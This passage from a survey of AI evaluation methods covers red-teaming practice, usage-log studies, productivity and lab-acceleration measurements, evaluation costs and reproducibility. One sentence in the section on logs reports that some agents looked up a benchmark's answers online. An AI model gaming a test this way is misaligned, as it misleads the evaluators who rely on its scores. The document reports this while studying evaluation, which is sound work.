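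Even a good red team can have little effect if its employer does not want to hear the results. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do or manage red teaming. Eleven said that testing began only after the software had been built, when fixing a serious problem would be expensive. One recalled a boss hinting on the fifth day of a test that the defending team should win. In another project, after testers exposed a basic flaw in weather software, managers ordered them to stop.

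Some testing was little more than compliance. One expert worked from a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and checked whether a government chatbot would repeat them. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, since regulators would go after the worst. Few teams consulted users, and Ren and colleagues got vague answers when they asked whom the testing was meant to protect. Most companies offered no formal psychological support to people who spent their days looking at disturbing content.

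The participants were young, more than half had less than a year's experience, and some were recommended by others in the study. Their accounts show that these pressures exist, but not how common they are or whether they are worse in China than elsewhere. The conflict of interest exists outside China too. Feffer and colleagues point out that internal teams may never recommend blocking a release, while outsiders who would recommend it often lack the power to make it happen.

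Majumdar and colleagues would start much earlier, by having people from different departments question whether a product needs AI at all and how it could harm the people it is meant to serve. This would avoid the late, expensive surprises that Ren and colleagues' participants described, though a company that ignores its testers late in development could also ignore them earlier.

### Structured instructions and matched raters

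*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor et al., 2024), from Google DeepMind, is the most thorough attempt to make red teaming more systematic. The researchers collected 8,360 conversations between 225 testers and one of the company's models. A program gave each tester a random combination of instructions, rather than an open-ended request to elicit anything harmful. These specified which rule to get the model to break, how hard to push, and what kind of use to imitate. For hate speech and stereotypes, they also named a demographic group. Testers could still choose the topic.

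Assigning targets to testers at random spreads their effort more evenly and makes some comparisons possible. The model was no more likely to produce harmful content about any one race or gender overall, but it was more likely to reproduce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. Testers who chose their own targets might not have covered enough combinations of race and gender to reveal this.

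The instructions did not make the tests resemble everyday problems. The researchers compared samples of conversations from STAR, Anthropic's exercise, DEF CON and real users who had flagged a response as undesirable. Conversations about advice and recommendations made up 30% of those that users had flagged, but only 1% of the STAR sample and less than 1% of each of the other two. Part of the difference may be because the test interface did not let testers upload documents. Users also flag what bothers them, which may not be what does the most harm. Still, developers who relied on red teaming alone would have missed much of what users complained about.

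Structured instructions also leave testers less freedom to pursue something unexpected while they work on an assigned rule. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that experts could treat the instructions as starting points. Evaluators could also divide the time between assigned and free testing, and report the results separately.

STAR also tested whether it matters who attacks the model and who rates the conversations. Raters who belonged to the group under attack judged that the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of conversations, compared with 41% for other raters. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. Members of the group more often objected to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes, while other raters more often objected when the model failed to contradict a user's offensive remark.

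Testers from the targeted group were not significantly more successful than other testers at producing harmful content about that group. The evidence for matching people to the targeted group is therefore stronger for raters than for testers. But the main reason to recruit testers who have experienced a prejudice is that they may find different problems, and success rates do not measure that.

When two raters' scores were at least two points apart on the four-point scale, a third rater read the conversation and both explanations, then gave their own score and reasons. The researchers kept all three scores and explanations. Some disagreements were about the rule itself, such as whether a fictional story containing a stereotype breaks it. A developer can settle that question by rewriting the rule, but would not learn of it from a majority vote.

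### What a report needs to contain

Clearer reporting would address several of the criticisms with little extra work. Feffer and colleagues offer a list of questions for organisers, covering the version of the system, its existing safeguards, the testers and their possible blind spots, the time and money spent, and who is responsible for fixing the problems found. They also want companies to name the important risks that nobody tested, so that readers do not assume those risks were tested and ruled out.

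Reports also need to state what their numbers count. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. The testers generated five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but the card does not report how many were harmful. If each of the four prompts produced between one and five harmful responses, the rate per response was between 0.2% and 1.2%. Users would care about this rate because they receive individual responses.

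## Usage logs, surveys and interviews

People who use an AI system for their own work run into its faults without looking for them. Researchers who study ordinary use can observe far more tasks than they could set up in an experiment, and they don't have to invent them. But they often don't know what the user wanted, whether the result was correct, or how the work would have gone without AI.

### Collecting conversations

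A company that runs a chatbot can log every conversation, but outside researchers need users to share theirs. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) describes LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with more than 25 models, and ShareLM, a browser plug-in that lets people review their chats and donate them to researchers.

Conversations can contain names, illnesses and business secrets, so analysts need a way to study them without reading them. A language model can summarise each conversation in a sentence that leaves out identifying details. A program then groups similar summaries and shows analysts only the groups that include many users. Analysts might learn from a month of a letter-writing assistant's logs that 900 firms ended a contract with a supplier and that 300 of them asked for a softer tone. They would not see a group of two firms involved in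 the same lawsuit, because the subject alone could identify the firms.

Leaving out small groups also hides rare failures. If the assistant invented a debt in letters to two suppliers, the analysts might never find out, particularly if the summaries cover only what the owners asked for.

Ojewale and colleagues protect users by giving them control over their data. Their browser extension, MonitrLLM, collects only the conversations that a user submits, lets the user delete them later, and identifies each user by a random code. The researchers also told participants not to submit private conversations, so their data can't show how well a chatbot handles sensitive problems.

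### What the user was trying to do

A log shows which tasks people attempt, how often they correct the system and when they stop. The same log can be consistent with opposite outcomes, as in the example of the letter to the supplier.

| In the log | If the assistant did well | If it did badly |
|---|---|---|
| The owner asks for three changes | Each draft helps the owner decide what to write | The assistant keeps misunderstanding the request |
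| The conversation ends after one draft | The owner sends the letter | The owner gives up and writes it by hand |
| The owner thanks the assistant | The letter is correct | The letter contains a mistake the owner hasn't noticed |

MonitrLLM addresses this by attaching the user's own account to the transcript. After a conversation with ChatGPT, the user clicks an icon and fills in a short form, describing the conversation, its purpose and how it went, and adding a link to the transcript and a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5. In a two-week pilot, 25 students at an American university contributed 194 usable reports. Two researchers read all the reports independently, then settled their disagreements. They counted a conversation as a failure only if the student's notes or rating showed that the student had not achieved their goal.

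By this measure, 45 of the conversations (23%) failed, although the average satisfaction rating was 4.19. Even the failed conversations averaged 3.02, in the middle of the scale. One student sent 16 follow-up messages and gave a rating of 4, but noted that about 10% of what the chatbot wrote was inaccurate, which was not apparent from the transcript.

The chatbot most often failed by misunderstanding the request, which happened in 15 conversations. In 10 others, it never produced a usable result despite repeated attempts, and in 7 it made factual errors. For 11 failures, the researchers could tell that the student was dissatisfied but not why. One student gave up on a long coding session because it had become too much work. In an ordinary log, that session would look like any other conversation that ended.

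About 119 conversations had follow-up messages, and about 36 of them (30%) failed, compared with 12% of those with a single message. Ojewale and colleagues therefore treat long conversations as a sign of difficulty. That is reasonable on average, but follow-ups are a poor way of detecting individual failures. A developer who treated every conversation with follow-ups as a failure would find four fifths of the failures, but 70% of the conversations they flagged would not have failed. For writing tasks, students sent follow-ups in 18 of 26 conversations but reported only seven failures, so at least 11 of the 18 had no reported failure.

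Participants chose which conversations to report, so the 23% doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT fails students. They may have reported a larger share of their failures because these seemed more worth reporting, but a student who believed a false answer would have reported a success. Ojewale and colleagues suggest also collecting a random sample of conversations. This would correct the selection bias, but an expert would still have to find the mistakes that users overlook.

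### More code without much more software

Even a correct and welcome result may be of little use if it creates work for someone else. In *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"*, Jabbour, Chang and colleagues (2025) recommend that evaluators look at the whole workflow, since people may use a model's output as a draft or as one piece of evidence among many. Software companies are a good place to study whole workflows because their tools record each step from the first line of code to the finished product.

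*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analyses about 300 million such records from 718 firms, covering January 2021 to March 2026. It compares agents with coding assistants, which suggest code as a programmer types.

The firms adopted these tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare firms that already had them with firms that did not. Suppose one firm adopts agents in March and another waits until September. Between spring and summer, the first firm's output rises from 100 code changes a month to 135, while the second firm's rises from 100 to 110. The estimated effect of the agents is 35 − 10, or 25 changes a month. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without agents the first firm would also have gained ten changes a month.

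Chen and Stratton defend this assumption by pointing out that the time a firm needs for legal and security checks varies a lot, for reasons that probably have little to do with its growth. However, a firm might buy agents just as it starts an ambitious project, in which case the estimated effect of the agents would include some of the project's extra code.

| Measure | Effect of assistants | Effect of agents |
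|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12%, could be chance | +30% |
| Saved changes to code | +9% | +20% |
| Pieces of code submitted for review | +5%, could be chance | +23% |
| Completed tasks and projects | Small gain, could be chance | Small gain, could be chance |

For agents, the data rule out an increase of more than 12% in completed work, well below the 30% increase in code. The tasks did not seem to get bigger. Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each one, and the average did not change.

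They trace the lost gains to code review, in which colleagues check new code before the firm uses it. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of the code for revision. Suppose, for example, that a team writes ten changes a week and has time to review 11. If agents raise the number of changes to 13, the team can still release only 11. If reviewing each change also takes 10% longer, the team can release only ten, the same as before.

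The study does not rule out a worthwhile benefit to firms, since the data are compatible with a gain of several per cent. Chen and Stratton also count a whole firm as an adopter even if some of its programmers never use the tools, which makes the effects look smaller than they are for active users. Firms may also get around the bottleneck, for example by moving people from writing code to reviewing it. But the result is a strong argument against measuring AI's contribution by the amount of code. Other researchers cannot easily check the analysis because it uses proprietary data from Jellyfish, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams.

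### When the tests run out

AI laboratories also study their own employees' use of AI, partly because fixed tests have become less informative about the best models. One example is METR's test of time horizon, the length of task on which a model succeeds half the time. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had few tasks long enough to show where the model starts to fail. For many of the longest ones, METR had also guessed how long a person would take instead of timing people.

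METR published new results on 20 November 2026 under a title that describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's employees considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models were still improving quickly at work that a program can check, such as coding, so a test limited to such work would have overstated AI's ability to do research.

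Longer tasks can still measure improvement as models get better, but someone has to write them and find out how long people take, and open-ended tasks also need expert judges. A laboratory's everyday work supplies new tasks without anyone having to write them. Staff also hand over harder tasks as the models improve, so this evidence doesn't saturate the way a benchmark does, but success rates from different months then refer to different tasks.

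### Research tasks at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI staff gave the company's agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and the agents completed an estimated 46% of them, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

A task counts as a success if the agent completes it without anyone stepping in. This standard is stricter than asking whether the agent was helpful, since an agent that does most of the work and then needs help has failed. Evaluators have to estimate how many hours the task would have taken a person, because people hand tasks to agents to avoid doing them themselves. They also have to judge whether the agent succeeded, since a researcher may leave an agent alone after giving up on it. Completion is easy to judge if the agent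 only had to report that a training run had crashed, and much harder if it had to propose a worthwhile experiment.

In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks that involved writing code to run finished models.

These differences matter because OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October. Suppose that agents always succeed at 80% of monitoring tasks and 20% of coding tasks. If monitoring makes up 5% of the tasks in March, the overall success rate is:

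0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20% = 23%

If monitoring makes up 43% of tasks in October, the overall success rate is 46%, even though the agents have not improved. The real agents probably did improve, given the progress METR found on fixed tasks, but the doubling could overstate the improvement. OpenAI could separate improvement in the agents from changes in the mix of tasks by calculating October's success rate for each type of task, then averaging those rates using March's task proportions.

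Anthropic has proposed a different measure, the share of AI research and development that AI performs, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. An agent that needs one correction near the end could therefore count as leading the task at Anthropic but failing it at OpenAI, so the 26% and the 46% are not comparable. Anthropic's figure also relies partly on ratings by Claude, which may favour its own work.

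OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also includes measures of activity. OpenAI's researchers each ran agents for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, 11 times as much as before. The report lists changed lines of code and experiments among the outputs of research, but Chen and Stratton's results suggest treating at least changed lines of code as an intermediate step. In its earlier *Research acceleration* report (September 2026), OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with such measures because research has many possible bottlenecks.

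Figures on code can also be read more optimistically. Anthropic reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, fed this figure into several standard economic models, and all implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. But he assumed that a line of code was as useful and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. If agents write three lines where a person would write one, much of the increase is just longer code.

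### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most ambitious attempt to combine such evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining test scores for released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team did not try the unreleased models.

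Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not have been surprised by a pace close to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR considered much more than benchmarks, but its central figure still depends on them, and it notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

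METR could compare Anthropic only with its own past, because no version of Anthropic works without AI, so it is difficult to tell what caused the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It guesses that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On that estimate, if the pace doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. But the 80% is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. The comparison could also mislead if the earlier period was unusually slow. If Anthropic's index normally rises by 12 points a year but rose by only 10 in that period, a later rise of 20 points would look like a doubling, although it would be only two thirds above the normal pace.

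Readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published assessment, and METR writes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that this information could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table shows readers where they have to trust METR, but it doesn't help them decide whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly. METR says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

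METR took no payment from Anthropic but depended on it for access, and it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

Independent access was still useful. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), however, in a private version of the same report Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A laboratory may want investors to think its research is fast and regulators to think it is not, so it's hard to know whether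 its figures are too high or too low.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation but supports a proposal for Congress to demand the full evidence behind the redacted report. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

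### Asking the staff

The quickest way to find out how much AI helps people is to ask them. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, which seems right given how far programmers' impressions differed from their measured speed in its first trial. Even if the answers were accurate, they would not contradict METR's factor of two, because someone who prepares an experiment 12 times faster may still have to wait for the same training run, and the experiment may still fail.

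Such questions are also ambiguous. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a fourfold gain could mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI altogether if its technical staff could instead do four hours' work in every hour, including meetings, thinking and writing. According to the post, a gain of this size is very unlikely. An employee who answers "four times" may be thinking only of writing code.

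Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by asking about speed and value separately. In a METR survey that did this, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. Respondents put the value multiplier at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026. Their answers were reasonably consistent with one another, but METR gives reasons to doubt that the gains are so large.

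OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40%. Thinking about a trade may lead people to consider what the agents are worth as well as how fast the work feels. But the trade was hypothetical, so people may still have answered carelessly.

A survey can also support a claim about safety. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, based partly on a staff survey about the use of its model. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk. One problem was the small sample. If 15 people were surveyed and all gave negative answers, the result would still be compatible with up to 18% of all staff disagreeing. The answer options were also too coarse, the questions were poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted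 a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence such as its own tests of the model.

Anthropic used a larger sample to study its own engineers, surveying 132 and interviewing 53. If the 132 were a random sample, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points. The 53 interviews would give a less precise estimate of how common an opinion was, but they would be good for discovering opinions, since an experience shared by one engineer in 20 would have a 93% chance of coming up at least once. These figures don't account for the engineers assessing their employer's product, or having to guess how they would have worked without it.

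Interviews are most useful when people describe what they do differently, because others can then look for evidence of the change. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried many more. A laboratory can check its records to see whether experiments per person rose and whether the additional ones led to anything it kept. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the main reason for the faster progress. OpenAI's researchers complained about "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgement, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped to generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

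## What the methods cost and whether their results can be reproduced

METR's assessment of Anthropic took a small team 11 weeks, and new models can appear faster than that. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported that Claude Fable 5 entered a combined index of benchmarks in first place on 9 June 2026. By 6 August, it ranked Claude Opus 5 first. The cost of an evaluation therefore depends on how much of the work evaluators must repeat for each new model.

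### The price of running a benchmark

Benchmarks need no participants, but evaluators pay for everything the model reads and writes. Agents read and write a lot because they take many steps and reread their earlier work at each one. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts by nine models at tasks from nine benchmarks.

Testing one agent can cost anywhere from a few dollars to thousands. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists costs of $7.80 to $2,829 for GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches and reasoning, and about $9,500 for PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce 20 machine learning papers. Smaller benchmarks can cost much less. Running all 40 tasks of *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of financial work for construction firms, five times each would cost about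 $57 with Claude Opus 4.8, or more if the model reasons at length.

Most published costs cover a single run. Repeating the $40,000 evaluation eight times to measure reliability would cost about $320,000. Testing several scaffolds multiplies the cost again, and the more expensive scaffolds don't always score higher. On one web navigation benchmark, an agent that cost $1,577 to test scored 40%, while another that cost $171 scored 42%.

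Evaluators can save a lot on simple question-and-answer benchmarks, because a few questions often account for most of the differences between models. Researchers cut MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. For agents, Hugging Face reports that choosing tasks of medium difficulty cuts the cost by a factor of only 2 to 3.5 while keeping the ranking the same. *EarlyEval* (2026) also describes how to save money by stopping an agent once a program can predict whether it will succeed.

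Testing costs have also risen as models have become more capable. Testing GPT-4o cost Artificial Analysis $109, according to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*. In June 2026, running just one benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, on Claude Fable 5 cost it about $2,200. Writing a new benchmark can cost more than running one. A testing company told Axios that a harder cybersecurity benchmark would require it to buy unpublished software vulnerabilities, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

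### Four ways to ask for a rating

Human ratings sometimes cost no more than this, and the wording of the question greatly affects the cost. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues compared four rating methods at Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. Twenty people each used one method to judge the same eight texts, two from each of four models, on criteria such as correctness and readability. The researchers then estimated how many people each method would need to detect differences between the models reliably, and what it would cost to pay them €12 an hour.

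| Rating method | Minutes per person | People needed | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate each text on a five-point scale | 26 | 32 | €169 |
| Say whether each text meets each criterion | 33 | 382 | €2,492 |
| Pick the best and worst of four texts | 38 | 285 | €2,179 |
| Choose between two texts | 61 | 299 | €3,673 |

Choosing between two texts took longest because eight texts form 28 pairs. Doubling the number of texts to sixteen would give 120 pairs, but would only double the time needed to rate each text separately. A five-point scale also records how much better one text is than another, which a yes-or-no answer doesn't.

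The numbers of people needed are much less certain than the times, because they depend on results from only five people per method. GPT-4 ranked first and Mistral last overall with all four methods. Llama 2 ranked second with three of them but third when people chose from pairs, a difference that could be due to chance.

The researchers also watched people work and interviewed them afterwards. Nine of the 20 said they had trouble deciding whether a text was honest, partly because they thought honesty depended on the writer's feelings or intentions. Their ratings looked like any others, so without the interviews the researchers would not have known that the criterion confused them. People seldom used the comment box unless reminded. Popp and colleagues recommend combining five-point ratings with spoken feedback, but this requires a supervisor to be present, and the €169 does not include the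 supervisor's pay.

### Costs across the methods

Published studies rarely give a full budget, so the table includes both pay and hours of work. In its example of a prototype study, taken from *SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 12 journalists each received $30 for trying out a tool and giving an interview. Some totals are calculated from the studies' published figures, and none include the researchers' own time.

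| Method and example | Cost of the example | What a new model requires |
|---|---|---|
| Agent benchmark: one agent on GAIA | $8 to $2,829 | A new run |
| Expert review: 220 GDPval tasks | 1,480 hours to do the tasks by hand, 400 hours to review one model's work once | Only the review |
| Preference votes: Chatbot Arena | Volunteers' time and the use of two models per vote | Votes on the new model |
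| Short user experiment: medical advice | 1,298 people, up to two scenarios each | A new group of users, and usually a new control group |
| Long user experiment: METR's first programming trial | 490 hours, or $74,000 at $150 an hour | A new trial |
| Laboratory trial: novices in biology | 153 people for up to 156 hours each | A new trial |
| Prototype study: a tool for journalists | 12 people for up to an hour each, $360 | New sessions, perhaps with the old criteria |
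| Qualitative red teaming: stereotypes about Korean graduates | 20 people for about two hours each | New attempts and interviews |
| Usage reports: students using ChatGPT | 25 students over two weeks, 194 reports read by two researchers | New reports |

Small qualitative studies cost more than participants' pay suggests, since researchers may spend longer transcribing and coding an interview than holding it. But the findings can also stay useful for longer than a benchmark score, which applies only to the model tested. For example, a criterion that journalists helped to develop may still be useful for the next model.

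### How many people an experiment needs

Suppose 40% of people complete a task without AI, and researchers want to know whether a model raises this to 50%. They usually accept a 5% risk of finding an effect where there is none and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. These choices give the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the size of each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5] / (0.5 − 0.4)² = 384

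A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so the researchers need about 390 people per group, or 780 in all. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the success rates, so detecting smaller effects takes many more people. If the model raised success only to 45%, they would need about 1,530 people per group.

The experiment with 780 people would cost about €9,400 in pay if the task took an hour and each person earned €12. Paying 780 programmers METR's original rate of $150 an hour for a two-hour task would cost $234,000. Artificial Analysis lists four new models between 17 and 20 November 2026. Testing each one separately would take 3,120 people, or 1,950 if the tests shared one control group. Researchers could not keep using the same control group for long, because people's habits and the other tools available to them also change.

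Time may be a tighter limit than money. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Few teams could recruit and test 780 people that quickly, so large user experiments will usually evaluate models already in use.

Researchers need fewer participants if they measure performance in more detail than success or failure, or have each person work both with and without AI. After trial runs with volunteers, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes that uplift studies should aim for a rich description of how AI changes what people do, rather than for statistical power. This approach suits a developer who wants to know where novices get stuck, but a small study can't show that a model makes no difference. With ten people per group, researchers would detect a rise in the success rate from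 40% to 50% less than 10% of the time.

### Running the same study again

Researchers can check a result by repeating a study only if they know what the original researchers did. ReproHum, a research project on human evaluations of language systems, planned to have several laboratories repeat published studies but had to abandon the plan. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*.

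Researchers found 177 papers from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned human evaluation in two leading publications on language technology. They excluded 61, including papers that only discussed human evaluation, studies that used specialists such as doctors, and studies that would have cost over $2,000 in participant pay to repeat. Of the remaining 116, fewer than 5% gave enough public information for someone else to repeat the evaluation. In 59 papers, even the number of participants was unclear.

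The researchers wrote to all 116 papers' authors and received replies about 39% of the papers. Many authors had changed jobs and no longer had the files, and some worked for companies that would not release them. The team obtained complete details for only 15 papers, or 13%. It chose six experiments to repeat and found flaws in five, which meant that some of the original conclusions could not be trusted.

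ReproHum now corrects and standardises a study before having it run twice, then compares the two new results with each other. This should show which kinds of evaluation give stable results, but not whether the published findings were right.

Reporting may have improved since 2022, and authors who did not reply may have had good records. However, the project left out expensive studies and those with specialists, so it offers little evidence about expert reviews and long experiments. These matter most for open-ended work and would be even harder to repeat.

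### Rating the same outputs again

Even a perfectly documented study can give a different result when repeated. Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility* that one cause is variation between the samples of evaluators or of the items they judge. For example, suppose 30 business owners rate a letter from 1 to 5, and their ratings typically differ from the average by about one point. If another 30 owners rate the same letter, the two averages could easily differ by a quarter of a point by chance.

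Raters can also apply different standards, as when maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written code that their own projects had previously accepted. Evaluators can measure this inconsistency cheaply by having new raters judge some of the outputs and the original raters judge others again after a few weeks. Popp and colleagues did not do this, so their comparison shows which method is cheapest but not which is most reliable.

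Fatigue doesn't affect an LLM judge's scores, but the judge's maker may replace the model. When Artificial Analysis upgraded its judges in August 2026, scores rose slightly and the ranking of models stayed largely the same. The update also changed one of the benchmarks, so the new judges may not account for the whole rise. To compare scores over time, evaluators can save the old outputs and rescore them with the new judge.

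### Repeating a study with a new model

Researchers may not notice that the model has changed. Kapoor and colleagues found that some companies replace a model without telling customers and keep offering it under the same name. Popp and colleagues collected their texts over two months and warn that model updates during that time may have affected the texts.

Some conclusions are more likely than others to hold after a model has clearly changed. In the medical study, the rate at which GPT-4o named a relevant condition applies only to that system. The finding that users often left out important symptoms is partly about people and is probably still true. Whether these omissions still lead to bad advice depends on whether newer models ask about the missing symptoms.

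Researchers can therefore repeat the part of a study whose result is most likely to have changed. They could give a new model the incomplete first messages from the old conversations and check whether it asks the right questions. If it does, the old result may no longer hold, which is a good reason to pay for another experiment with users.

### Plans, logs and reporting cards

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects 33 recommendations for experiments with users. One is preregistration, in which researchers publish their main outcome and planned analysis before they collect data. Without it, they could measure ten outcomes and report only the best result. If AI had no effect on any outcome and the results were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% significance level would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

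The guidelines also recommend stronger statistical evidence for new claims, reducing the accepted risk of a false positive from 5% to 0.5%. In the earlier example, this would raise the number of people per group from about 390 to about 650. The stricter standard suits claims that will influence policy, but it would make many experiments impractical for university teams. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines as a whole leads to better studies.

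Researchers should also share their data, because results can depend on the analysis. The guidelines cite a large project in which other researchers reanalysed data from the social and behavioural sciences. They reached the same broad conclusion 74% of the time, but their estimates closely matched the originals only 34% of the time. Readers should therefore treat an uplift of 1.8 times as less exact than it looks, even before anyone repeats the experiment.

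Evaluations of commercial models need good records because researchers can lose access to the model. If they record the exact version, settings, instructions, conversations and outputs, others can rate the outputs again even after the company withdraws the model. Kapoor and colleagues published all their agents' logs. An automated analysis of some of these logs showed that certain agents had looked up a benchmark's answers online and that one scaffold had leaked data, so the team discarded that scaffold's results. Sharing logs also saves other researchers the cost of repeating the runs. Privacy makes conversations with real users harder to publish.

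SPHERE is a short reporting card for studies of people using AI systems. Researchers use it to state what they evaluated, how, with whom, for how long, and how they checked the evaluation itself. Ma and colleagues used these questions to review 39 systems described in papers from 2022 to 2024. Only five of the papers had more than 30 participants, and only two reported on the system in everyday use, one for three days and the other for over six months. Fewer than half used both qualitative and quantitative methods and tested both the system's outputs and its practical use.

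To test the card, the researchers asked two doctoral students to read a study's paper and plan how they would repeat the study, then revise the plan after seeing the study's card. One student's first plan left out the automated evaluation and the case study, but the revised plan included them. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since rereading the paper might have helped too. Ma and colleagues also worry that people will fill in the card with as little as possible. Their own example card, for the journalists' tool, omits the model version, which anyone repeating the study would need.

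### An audit trail for interpretive work

Interviews, design sessions and qualitative red teaming can't be repeated exactly, because another researcher would ask different follow-up questions and notice different things. Readers can still check how a team reached its conclusions if the team keeps an audit trail, a record linking the original material to the findings.

Suppose an owner says that a draft letter sounds as if a bank wrote it. One researcher labels the remark "too formal". After reading more interviews, the team merges this label into the theme "ignores the relationship with the supplier". The audit trail would contain the remark, the label, the theme, the reason for the change, and any interviews that don't fit the theme, such as one with an owner who wanted a formal letter. A reader who thinks the owner disliked only the long words could check the transcript.

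*Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a study of AI safety and ethics researchers, documents several of these steps. Its first author drew up a list of labels from the research questions and the interviews, two others refined it by coding independently, and the whole team agreed on the themes. The paper also describes the authors' backgrounds, which helps readers judge what the authors might have overlooked. By contrast, Ma and colleagues found seven language technology papers that presented case studies or selected examples without explaining how the authors chose them. Readers can't tell whether those examples are typical or just the most striking.

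## Combining qualitative and quantitative evidence

An audit trail shows how researchers got from one owner's remark to the finding that an assistant ignores the relationship with the supplier, but not how many letters have this fault. Researchers can find that out by counting, but only after somebody has noticed the fault and defined it. They therefore use open-ended methods to decide what to count, and sometimes again afterwards to explain the numbers.

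### From complaints to a scoring guide

Suppose researchers watch 12 owners write letters with an assistant and code the faults. Invented facts, missing dates and the wrong tone recur. The researchers turn these into a rubric, a scoring guide that states what a draft must do to earn each point. A draft might fail on tone if its greeting is more formal than the one in the owner's last email to the supplier. An LLM judge applies the rubric to 5,000 drafts and fails 30% of them on tone. Finally, 200 new owners use the assistant, and the researchers record which drafts they send unchanged.

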